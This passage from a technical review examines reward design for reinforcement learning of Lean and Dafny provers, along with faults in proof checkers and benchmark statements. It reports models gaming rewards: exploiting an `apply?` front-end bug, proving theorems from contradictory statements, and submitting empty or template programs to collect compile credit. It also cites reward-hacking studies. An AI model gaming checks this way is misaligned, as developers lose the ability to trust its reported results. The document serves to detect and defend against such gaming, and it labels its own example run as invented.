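Kim and Yun report two further variants, a harsher penalty of −0.5 after an error and credit based on the sum of later rewards. With 64 attempts on ProofNet, all eight variants scored below the model trained on the verdict alone, but with 32 attempts, six of the eight scored above it. They tested every variant on the same problems as the main method and mention no separate validation set. If they chose the final settings after seeing these scores, the main result is partly due to luck.

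### Rewarding tactics for the goals they close

Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, used the number of open goals as a training reward. They started from ReProver, a model that retrieves possibly useful lemmas from Lean's library and writes one tactic at a time. For each proof state in a set of human proofs, the model proposed eight tactics and Lean tried each one. A tactic that Lean rejected earned 0. A valid one earned

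2 ln(1 + e^(0.5 × (goals before − goals after)))

Closing one goal therefore earns 1.95, leaving the number of goals unchanged earns 1.39, and opening one more earns 0.95 (derived here). Every valid tactic earns a positive reward, and closing more goals earns a larger one.

This reward has no separate component for a finished proof. In the "q and p" example, `constructor` scores lower than a step that changes nothing. But the model could not accumulate reward by adding such steps, because training scored each tactic on its own and then moved to the next state in the human proof. The model also always started from a state that could lead to a complete proof.

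Rajaee and colleagues also trained versions on validity alone, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. In each pair, the preferred tactic was valid and the rejected one was invalid. Some versions used a fixed set of pairs, and others kept generating new pairs from the model as it improved. The table gives one version of each kind.

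| Training | Valid tactics among the top 8 | States with no valid tactic | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver before further training | 40.8% | 12.7% | 52.76% |
| Validity, fixed pairs | 37.8% | 29.1% | 33.18% |
| Validity, refreshed pairs | 44.8% | 11.9% | 50.85% |
| Goal count, GRPO | 51.0% | 7.4% | 53.21% |

With refreshed pairs, the model improved on a local signal, writing more valid tactics, but proved fewer theorems. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that validity was correlated with length in the training pairs, and that this biased the model towards longer tactics that were not necessarily useful. The average tactic did grow from 22 to 27 tokens.

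The goal-count reward raised the share of theorems proved by 0.45 percentage points. On a second test set, whose proofs need lemmas absent from the training proofs, the share rose from 40.86% to 41.11%. The paper gives no spread for either result. A clearer benefit was that search with the trained model was up to 20% faster. The comparison with DPO cannot show that counting goals helped, because the algorithm changed along with the reward. Rajaee and colleagues also did not train a version on accepted proofs alone.

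The trained model also did worse on longer proofs. It missed only one of the theorems that ReProver proved in one step, but it missed more of those that needed more steps. Rajaee and colleagues suggest looking more than one step ahead, since their reward covers only the immediate effect of a tactic.

### Partial credit in program verification

Ma and colleagues found the largest gain from a dense reward. They used Dafny, a verifier that turns a program's specification into proof obligations, such as showing that the result is correct and that no array access goes out of bounds. Dafny passes these to an automatic solver and reports which ones fail. It has no tactics or Lean-style kernel, but its verdict plays the same role as a kernel's.

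The pipeline fixes the list of obligations that earn partial credit before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by setting itself easy subgoals, as it can when the reward counts subgoals the model chose. The reward also adds 2 for full verification and deducts 1 or 3 when the model tampers with the specification or assumes what it should prove.

The experiment had two tasks. In code generation, the model wrote both the program and its proof. In annotation repair, it received a correct program and supplied only the proof hints that Dafny needed. The table gives numbers of held-out programs, calculated here from the published percentages.

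| Training of the 35-billion-parameter model | Code generation, out of 124 | Annotation repair, out of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 87 |
| Pass or fail | 88 | 97 |
| Partial credit | 116 | 99 |

The two-program gap in repair is negligible, but the 28-program gap in code generation is hard to attribute to chance. Ma and colleagues chose each run's best-scoring checkpoint on these same held-out programs, which inflates all the trained scores and could easily account for the two-program gap. The two code-generation runs used the same number of steps and attempts.

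The cause of the gap is less clear. Ma and colleagues attribute it to groups in which every attempt fails. But the model already verified 66% of held-out programs before training. If it had succeeded at that rate on every program, fewer than one in 5,000 groups of eight attempts would have failed completely (derived here). Their explanation therefore holds only if the failures were concentrated on programs the model almost never verified.

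Other differences may have contributed to the gap. The pass-or-fail reward dropped the penalties for tampering as well as the partial credit. Code generation also used a frozen helper model that could complete the main model's proofs, and the helper in the pass-or-fail run had been trained on a pass-or-fail reward. The helper cannot explain most of the gap, because the run with partial credit and no helper still verified 88.7%.

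The hardest task, repairing annotations for models of real Python projects, had no control run with a pass-or-fail reward. With partial credit, the share verified rose from 3.1% to 68.8%. Language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained on the same reward never got above 3.4% and ended at zero, so the dense reward was not enough for models too weak for the task.

Ma and colleagues describe several reward designs that failed. When all obligations had equal weight, a program with trivial loop invariants and no proof of its main claim scored about as well as one that proved the claim for a simple case. Rewarding each turn taught the model to pad its attempts. Without a penalty of 1.5 for submitting nothing, the model increasingly gave up during the first twenty training steps. When they replaced group comparisons with a learned estimate of expected reward, training reward rose while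 held-out success fell. They found that the estimate had learned to predict the large penalties instead of the partial credit, so the policy learned to avoid penalties more than to finish proofs.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, tried a much cruder reward for Dafny. A verified program earned 1, and one that compiled without verifying earned 0.1. In the first run, a 7-billion-parameter model's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, but many of the specifications were too weak to require a real solution. Tan also found that the model had converged on templates that compiled whether or not they verified.

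After Tan removed the weak specifications, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The thesis's abstract reports the last figure as a verified pass rate of 9.7%, but it includes the 0.1 credit for compiling. A reward of 0.247 implies that between 16% and 25% of programs verified, and a reward of 0.097 implies between 0% and 9.7%, so the share that verified fell by at least six percentage points. A model whose programs nearly always compiled but never verified would also have earned about 0.097 (derived here), and Tan's data do not show whether the model had switched to collecting the credit for compiling.

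In a later run that measured compiling and verifying separately, Tan trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could revise a program up to three times after reading Dafny's errors. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that verified rose from 1–2% to about 10%. A program has to compile before it can verify, so this gap alone doesn't indicate gaming. But after a failed first attempt, about half of the training episodes collapsed into empty or nearly empty edits. In one example, the model submitted an empty function body, which compiled and so qualified for the 0.1 reward.

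Within four attempts, the model verified 5.4% of held-out tasks before training and 31.1% at the end. Tan did not train the same model on a pass-or-fail reward, so the experiment can't show how much the credit for compiling contributed.

### Provers trained on acceptance alone or nearly so

Many recent provers are trained without dense rewards. Kim and Yun list Kimina-Prover, Leanabell-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 among the systems that use Lean during training only to check whole proofs. Most of the rewards that developers do add concern format or structure.

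| Prover | Reward for the verdict | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1 or 0 | Consistency with the planned lemmas, early in training only |
| Seed-Prover | Checked reward | Penalty for the wrong format |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 1 or −1 | None for quality |
| Leanabell-Prover-V2 | About 1.0 for success | About 0.2 for format |

According to Tan, Seed-Prover 1.5 solves nearly 88% of PutnamBench. A prover can therefore perform very well without credit for partial proofs, but a result from one large system doesn't show that such credit would have been useless.

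Developers' reasons for using binary rewards are mostly practical. Tan notes that a verifier gives the same verdict every time under fixed settings and needs neither human labels nor a learned reward model. Ren and colleagues dealt with the sparse signal through their choice of theorems rather than extra rewards. The extra rewards tried in Leanabell-Prover-V2 brought no clear gain.

Choosing suitable theorems can replace much of what a dense reward supplies. Tan gives the probability that a group of size G contains both successes and failures, and so is useful under a binary reward, as

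1 − P^G − (1 − P)^G

The chance that a group of attempts includes both a success and a failure is highest when the success rate P is 50%. For groups of four, the chance is 87.5% when P is 50%, 34% when P is 10% or 90%, and 4% when P is 1%. For groups of 32, it is still 97% when P is 10% (derived here).

These figures explain why dense rewards appeal most to developers with small budgets. Groups of four attempts, like Kim and Yun's, often contain no proof, and tactic scores still gave their model something to learn from in those groups. A laboratory that can run 32 attempts per theorem needs these scores less. Small models also benefit from them because they fail more often, though Ma and colleagues' results for their smallest models show that this benefit has limits.

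The evidence only partly supports the idea that simple rewards are enough for solvable theorems. Kim and Yun trained on theorems that already had accepted proofs, and tactic scores made little difference. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the model began with a 67% success rate on the repair task and almost the same rate on the code-generation task. Partial credit led to two more successful programs in repair and 28 more in code generation, so an average success rate is evidently not enough to predict whether a dense reward will help. None of these experiments varied both the reward and the difficulty of the training problems.

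### What the comparisons leave unmeasured

To find out whether a prover earns more auxiliary reward without proving more theorems, developers would have to record auxiliary reward and the number of theorems proved separately, and compare both with a run trained on the binary reward alone.

| Experiment | Control trained on the verdict alone | Auxiliary reward and success recorded separately |
|---|---|---|
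| Kim and Yun | Yes | No, since tactic scores include 1 for every tactic in an accepted proof |
| Rajaee and colleagues | No | Partly, through the share of valid tactics |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes, on one benchmark | No, since the plotted reward includes the bonus for full verification |
| Tan | No | Yes, in the later run |

Kim and Yun plot the average tactic score during training, and it rises more steadily when the verdict is added. But this average would rise with the success rate even if failed proofs did not improve. Ma and colleagues report that reward and held-out success moved together in their main runs, which is reassuring about the reward as a whole. Since full verification earns the largest part of that reward, though, the curves might not show a rise in partial credit for failed proofs.

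None of the four studies reports dense and binary runs with matched compute, several training seeds and a separate curve for auxiliary reward. Repeating Kim and Yun's comparison this way would be feasible. If miniF2F scores had a standard deviation of one point between training runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point gap would require about ten runs with each type of reward. At 21 to 23 hours per run, the twenty runs would take about 18 days on their four GPUs (derived here).

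## Where the check itself can be wrong

These comparisons all count a theorem as proved when the pipeline's check accepts an attempt, but a check can accept an attempt that proves nothing. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies for the reward the pipeline actually gives, so if the check has a flaw, shaping preserves a policy that exploits the flaw just as well as one that proves theorems.

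Suppose honest attempts at a theorem succeed 5% of the time, and a trick gets a bad proof past the check 60% of the time. The average reward is then 0.60 for the trick and 0.05 for honest attempts. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from both, so the trick still has the higher average reward. Reserving a bonus for accepted proofs doesn't help either, because bad proofs that pass the check also get the bonus. GRPO reinforces the trick most strongly on theorems the model can't prove, because a lone accepted attempt gets the largest advantage in its group even if the proof is bad.

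Faults can occur in Lean's front end (the parser and elaborator), the kernel, or the pipeline's rules on axioms and checking time. The theorem statement usually comes from a separate dataset, which may also contain errors.

### The front end

In 2025, Lean users discovered that three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were invalid. All three used `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a lemma that fits the goal and leaves a placeholder like `sorry` if it can't close the goal. In some circumstances, older versions of the front end hid the warning about the placeholder and left the theorem out of Lean's records. The kernel never checked the theorem, and Lean reported no error.

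One of the three was a miniF2F proof and the other two were PutnamBench proofs from the 7-billion-parameter version, according to Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on the Lean community's discussion forum. The developers had checked proofs only through an interactive Lean session. Rute also considered stricter checks. Building the proofs as a normal Lean project would have missed the fault. So would lean4checker, which reruns the kernel on stored proofs, because no theorem had been stored. Asking Lean which axioms the theorem used would have exposed the fault, because Lean would have returned an error that no such theorem existed. Similarly, according to the original bug report in the Zulip Chat Archive, the developers only had to confirm that the theorem existed after the proof ran.

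Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, say the fault affected Lean versions before 4.20.0. Rute expected the correction to change DeepSeek's miniF2F score by a single problem, but *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* shows that the fault had a much larger effect on PutnamBench. The paper tested three provers on four benchmarks in Lean 4.15.0, which still had the fault, and used Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that compiled. It found no bad proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a 7-billion-parameter Kimina prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had none on miniF2F or two physics benchmarks, but many on the 659 PutnamBench problems.

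| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Bad proofs | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Search guided by Lean's verdicts, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Search guided by Lean's verdicts, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

All the bad proofs had passed the usual scan for the word `sorry`. Before the audit, plain sampling seemed to solve five more problems with four times as many attempts, but four of those five gains were false. The researchers suggest that the search method produces more of whatever the model already does, and they do not blame it for the higher counts. Each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run, so the exact counts could shift, but 19 bad proofs out of 44 is too many to dismiss.

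Bad proofs can make up a large share of accepted proofs when real ones are rare. If an attempt has probability P of being a real proof and probability F of being a bad proof that the check accepts, the bad share of accepted proofs is F/(P + F). With F at 1%, that share is about 2% when P is 50%, and 50% when P is 1% (derived here). A flawed check therefore does the most harm on the hard theorems that lead developers to add auxiliary reward.

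The model did not need to understand the flaw to be rewarded for using it. In one of the three false proofs, the model used `apply?` in a failed attempt to prove a true inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. GRPO raises the probability of whatever text the check accepted, whether the model wrote it on purpose or by accident. GasStationManager (2025) argues in another forum post, *A more robust RL pipeline?*, that a model exploring for long enough will find any such flaw and that training will reinforce its use.

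### Extra axioms and compiled code

Most Lean proofs depend on at most three standard axioms, but the tactic `native_decide` adds another. To prove that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, for example, it can compile and run a program that counts them. The kernel does not repeat the count. It relies on an axiom that the compiled program's answer is correct, so anyone who accepts the proof also trusts Lean's compiler. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have allowed proofs of `False`, from which any statement follows, and recommend banning or restricting the tactic.

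GasStationManager ran SafeVerify, a stricter checker, on Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions and found that 11 used `native_decide` and all the others passed. In one of the 11, the tactic counted the elements of a small set, which looks harmless. A pipeline that bans the tactic will therefore reject some proofs of true theorems, while one that allows it rewards whatever the compiled code returns. GasStationManager points out that developers who want guarantees about running programs have to trust the compiler anyway.

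*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry` or needed extra axioms beyond those for compiled code. When compiled code was also disallowed, all the DeepSeek proofs still passed, but 11 Kimina proofs failed because they used `native_decide`. The audited release presumably no longer included DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof from 2025.

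If the 635 proofs were a random sample, finding no `sorry` among them would put the true rate of `sorry` below about 0.5% with 95% confidence (derived here). But developers choose which proofs to publish and can correct them first, so the audit is weak evidence of what a check accepts during training. Yang and colleagues also found that the "released proofs" for Goedel-Prover-V2 on miniF2F were just the benchmark statements with `sorry` in place of each proof, so there was nothing to audit.

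Code outside the kernel has continued to cause checking errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts substrings, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed it in a release candidate for 4.34.0. Trail of Bits found the fault while testing a new code review method with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

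### The kernel

A flaw in the kernel is more serious because every other guarantee depends on the kernel. Lean's developers fixed two such flaws within a week in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the first flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the version 4.32.1 notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could make it accept a proof of `False`, though such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. The flaw did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Comparator checks an exported copy of the proof and allows only a conservative set of axioms.

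Ramana Kumar found the second flaw, and comparator didn't stop it. On 25 July, Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released it in version 4.32.2 the same day.

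*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by the forum user skybrian, quotes at length from Leonardo de Moura's postmortem of the episode. The kernel had skipped a check on nested inductive types, which are data types defined partly in terms of other data types that contain them. De Moura calls this a bug in the implementation and says the underlying logic is sound. The bug could be reached only through metaprogramming, by writing code that sends definitions directly to the kernel, because the front end would have rejected the faulty definition.

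Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel written in Rust. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar used a week-old version that had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and a fix was available. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's flaw because its code for handling these types was ported from the official kernel. Kumar believes the two bugs came to light so close together by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug.

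The August release, version 4.33.0, lists these two repairs among a dozen kernel changes. Lean (2026) labels five of the changes as fixes for soundness problems and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Two of the five affected users of comparator. A later fix dealt with the reverse of the Collatz case, in which nanoda accepted the bad proof and the developers believe lean4lean did not have the bug (Lean, 2026). According to Lean's June slides (2026), disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that "neither would catch alone". Agreement between two kernels is weaker evidence if one is a copy of the other or out of date. In the notes for version 4.32.2, Lean (2026) urges anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

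People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case.

None of the audits described here caught a trained prover exploiting a kernel bug, but two of them could easily have missed it. Yang and colleagues' audit and the audit of the search both relied on Lean's own list of axioms. A proof that exploits a kernel bug can have a clean list, because the kernel accepted the false step. A pipeline can lower the risk by rejecting attempts that contain metaprogramming, which ordinary tactic proofs don't need (derived here). Rute wrote in December 2025 that AI exploitation of Lean's quirks had been rare so far (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). The July cases show that newer models can help people find kernel bugs when asked, which is some reason to expect more exploits of such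 bugs in training.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Even a perfect kernel certifies only the formal statement it receives. One MiniF2F problem states that (11^(1/4))^(3x − 3) = 1/5 and asks for the value of (11^(1/4))^(6x + 2). In the formal version, Lean evaluated 1/4 as a division of whole numbers, which rounds down to 0. Because 11⁰ is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, the hypothesis became 1 = 1/5. Any conclusion can be proved from a false hypothesis, including the required answer.

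DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the theorem from this contradiction, according to Thomas Zhu in Rute's thread *ProverBench* (2025). Kimina-Prover did not solve it. Zhu suspected that DeepSeek's model had learned during reinforcement learning to recognise and exploit errors in formal statements. He submitted a correction, and the Kimina team added it to their version of the benchmark. DeepSeek's proof is a valid proof of the theorem as written, so a stricter checker would not have rejected it.

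Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how common such errors are by running automatic checkers over 10,318 statements from five benchmarks and their variants. Many of these statements are copies of the same problem. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, most of them about hazards such as a possible division by zero, and a statement with such a warning may still be correct. But 398 warnings came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a contradictory hypothesis.

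| Benchmark | Statements | Certified problems |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected version | 371 | 1 |
| miniF2F, one early version | 488 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 0 |

ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with its prover, accounts for more than half of the certified faults. Some of its hypotheses were written as axioms. For example, one informal problem concerns a linear function whose value at (1, 0) is 3, but the formal version declares as an axiom that every linear function has this value there. Because the axiom is false, a prover can derive anything from it. Excluding ProverBench, the checkers certified 190 faults in 9,993 statements, or about 1.9% (derived here). This is a lower bound, because these tools can't judge whether a statement that is neither contradictory nor false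 matches its source in meaning.

Yang and colleagues tried to measure this mismatch with a language model that scores how similar the formal and informal versions are. It rated 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items as misaligned, within 1.2 points of the rate experts found in a separate study. The model may not have flagged the same items as the experts, so its rate is more useful for estimating how common misalignment is than for deciding which statements to delete.

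Errors in statements can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 statements with certified errors and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. On ProofNet, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the scores of the provers they tested.

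In training, unprovable statements leave the model to learn from ungated auxiliary reward alone, as described earlier. Contradictory statements instead make the checked reward too easy to earn. Suppose 1% of training statements are contradictory, and the model proves 90% of them but only 10% of the rest. About 8% of its accepted proofs would then be of contradictory statements (derived here). This problem doesn't involve auxiliary reward, so setting its weight to zero would not help.

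Some repairs are easy. Lean can silently declare a variable that a statement uses but doesn't declare, which hides typos, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise turning this feature off. They also advise keeping axioms out of datasets and searching for counterexamples before release. Provers can expose errors too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem posed by Paul Erdős whose formal version was weaker than he had intended. Nobody noticed the error until the prover Aristotle found a trivial proof.

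### Correct proofs that the check rejects

A check can also reject a correct proof, most often because it runs out of time. Kim and Yun trained their STP prover with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per proof. The 5-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer and too few attempts earned a reward. The other three limits did much better, and 15 seconds was best overall.

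The result at 5 seconds is consistent with how GRPO behaves when success is rare. Suppose a model writes a correct proof in 10% of attempts, but only a fifth of those proofs finish checking in time. The rewarded success rate then falls to 2%, and the share of groups of four with no accepted proof rises from 66% to 92% (derived here). If a group contains exactly one accepted proof, a correct proof that timed out gets the same advantage as a wrong one, about −0.58, so training discourages it.

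Proof-checking limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than a 30-second limit. Kim and Yun think that discarding slow proofs pushed the model towards shorter, less error-prone ones, and they suggest that this helps it generalise. They did not test that explanation separately, and the gap between 15 and 30 seconds could partly be variation between runs. With another prover, Milikic and colleagues found that a 60-second limit beat a 13-second one when the prover had one attempt per problem. Checking times depend on hardware and on how the model writes proofs, so neither study gives a limit that others can copy.

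A time limit therefore implicitly rewards speed, even when the developer has added no auxiliary reward. Unlike the gated penalties for checking time described earlier, it removes the whole reward at the limit. A proof that takes about 15 seconds might pass on a quiet machine and fail on a busy one, which adds noise to the reward (derived here). Until version 4.33.0, the kernel's depth limit for checking nested terms depended on the memory available to the program, so the same proof could also pass on one machine and fail on another. The limit is now a fixed setting.

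Changes to Lean's libraries can also cause false rejections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that a benchmark tied to one version of Lean can stop compiling within months as names and definitions change. A mathematically correct proof that uses an old lemma name fails in the same way, so the training pipeline has to use the version the model learned to write for.

False rejections are less dangerous than false acceptances because they never reward a bad proof. However, they lose training signal and bias the model towards proofs that check quickly.

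### Lean's verdict against learned judgments

Faults in the check are easier to judge when compared with the errors of whatever would replace it. Several developers have used language models to judge proofs or statements and have reported how often those judgments were wrong.

GasStationManager gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the false miniF2F proof that used `apply?`. Neither model had access to Lean, but both noticed that the `apply?` line didn't close its goal. Both then called a long proof that Lean had accepted invalid because they could not follow its chained tactics. Thomas Zhu pointed out that o3 had also listed nonexistent errors in the first proof, and that Opus 4 had missed some real ones. Both models did better on a few other proofs. The test was small, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

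In a larger test, Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of 92 formal statements contained each of six kinds of error, 552 questions in all. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real, and it answered 54.6% of the questions correctly. Always answering "no error" would have been right about 85% of the time (derived here). The model is still useful for choosing which statements a person should read, but a reward based on its answers would penalize many correct statements.

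The method in the search experiment on provers scored each proposed subgoal using a language model critic and the share of Lean attempts that compiled.

| Prover, 32 attempts on miniF2F | Plain sampling | Search with critic only | Search with critic and Lean's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.2% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 82.4% | 81.6% | 84.2% |

Search guided by the critic alone did slightly worse than no search, and the pattern was the same at 64 attempts. Adding Lean's verdict made search better than plain sampling for both provers. The experiment tested the critic as a guide during search, so the critic could do better or worse as a training reward.

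Heuristic rewards can fail on a similar scale. In the Lua experiment described earlier, a small credit for programs that merely ran cut the share of problems solved on one test set by more than a third. By contrast, the audit of 635 proofs found none that used `sorry` and 11 that relied on compiled code, and all 11 may be correct. The weakest point in the Lean pipeline is the theorem statement. About 2% of statements outside ProverBench have certified errors, and a looser measure suggests 15%.

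These rates come from finished provers, and training can change them quickly. A model that finds a flaw on one theorem is likely to try it on others, as the 19 bad PutnamBench proofs suggest. But once people know about a flaw in Lean's software, they can fix it and recheck every old proof. A reward based on a model's opinion can't be fixed as definitively, because the next version of the model will have different flaws.

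Developers disagree about how strict the check has to be during training. GasStationManager urges them to use the safest available checker throughout. Rute suggests using a fast checker in the training loop and regularly running a stricter one to look for faults. Strict checking may take less compute than it seems, because only accepted attempts need it. In a training step with 1,024 attempts, a 10% success rate leaves about 100 proofs to check a second time (derived here). Running those proofs through comparator and an up-to-date independent kernel would catch the `apply?` fault and most of the kernel bugs fixed in 2026. The choice of tool matters, because a fault discussed in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) in January got past lean4checker and SafeVerify but not comparator. Mixing theorems known to be false into the training set could reveal flaws that all of these tools miss.

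## Using checked success to detect divergence

Even an imperfect check gives developers a measure of success that does not depend on the auxiliary reward. If auxiliary reward rises during training while the share of accepted proofs stays flat or falls, the model may be learning to collect auxiliary reward instead of proving theorems. Total reward can hide this divergence because it can keep rising while success falls.

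### The procedure

A developer can watch for divergence in five steps.

1. Log the verdict g and the auxiliary reward a separately for every attempt, before weighting or normalising them.
2. At regular checkpoints, run the model on a fixed set of theorems that it never trains on. Keep the number of attempts, the sampling temperature, the length limit, the Lean version and the time limit the same each time.
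3. Re-check a sample of the accepted proofs with a stricter tool than the training loop uses, such as comparator.
4. Plot the success rate against the average auxiliary reward, with one point per checkpoint.
5. If auxiliary reward keeps rising and success does not, stop the run or change the reward.

The held-out theorems matter because success on training problems can be misleading. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes two reasoning tasks in which training accuracy rose steeply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. The held-out set should also be separate from the benchmark used for final results, since using a set of theorems to choose when to stop training inflates the score on that set.

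The re-checked sample should include proofs from training, because a model may have found a trick that works on only a few training theorems. If the stricter tool accepts all 300 proofs in a random sample, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the proofs it was drawn from are bad in a way the tool can detect (derived here).

In step 5, reducing the auxiliary reward's weight often doesn't help much, because GRPO cancels the weight in groups where every proof fails. Dropping those groups or giving auxiliary reward only to accepted proofs has more effect. The developer should also return to a checkpoint from before the divergence, since the model can keep habits it learned from a reward after that reward is gone.

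### An invented run

The numbers in this table are invented. At each checkpoint, the model makes ten attempts at each of 200 held-out theorems. Partial credit ranges from 0 to 1, an accepted proof earns 1, and λ = 0.2.

| Training step | Accepted, out of 2,000 | Success rate | Average a, all attempts | Average a, failed attempts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.156 |
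| 200 | 280 | 14.0% | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.209 |
| 400 | 320 | 16.0% | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.242 |
| 600 | 310 | 15.5% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.262 |
| 800 | 260 | 13.0% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.269 |
| 1,000 | 220 | 11.0% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.271 |

Up to step 400, auxiliary reward and success rise together. After that, auxiliary reward nearly doubles and success falls by five points, yet the total reward never drops.

The fall at step 600 is only ten proofs, and two checkpoints with the same true success rate would differ by at least that much about two times in three. The fall at step 800 is 60 proofs, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time (derived here). A developer who waits for two clear falls in a row would act at step 1,000. Step 400's top score is partly luck, so the developer should measure that checkpoint again with fresh attempts before restoring it.

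The re-check could change this interpretation. If the stricter tool rejected 100 of the 320 proofs from step 400, the real success rate at that step would be 11%, and most of the early gain would be false. The developer would then have to repair the check before adjusting the auxiliary reward.

A fall in success also doesn't prove that the auxiliary reward caused it. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* reports that training collapsed when the loss was averaged within each response first, which weakens the signal from long responses. Averaging over all tokens was more stable. To find the cause, a developer can continue from step 400 twice, once with partial credit and once without it (derived here).

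### What studies of proxy rewards have found

Researchers first measured this kind of divergence in training on human preferences, where a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and its score serves as a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can push a proxy before true quality suffers. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller proxy models on its judgments of pairs of answers.

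As a language model optimised a proxy, the gold reward rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) (derived here).

Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers. The same d meant very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods, but the methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. This is a reason to plot success against auxiliary reward in step 4. In their setup, a penalty for moving away from the starting model did no better than stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

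Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much preference data a proxy needs. They prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of gold reward among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this shape fitted closely. More data is therefore a slow remedy. At p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 24% (derived here).

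An experiment on programming comes closer to proof training, because both scores come from running code. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, rewarded models for the share of tests they passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes, and used the complete suite for the gold score. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. They dated the start of sustained hacking to step 164, when at least a quarter of programs passed the proxy tests but failed the gold tests in two consecutive evaluations. The gold pass rate had peaked about 60 steps before that, so a developer tracking it could have noticed the problem earlier.

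Requiring a fall in checked success at two evaluations in a row is a sensible rule for provers too. If a developer tests for a fall at each of 20 checkpoints at the 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts that chance to about 4% (derived here).

### Why a formal check is a good reference

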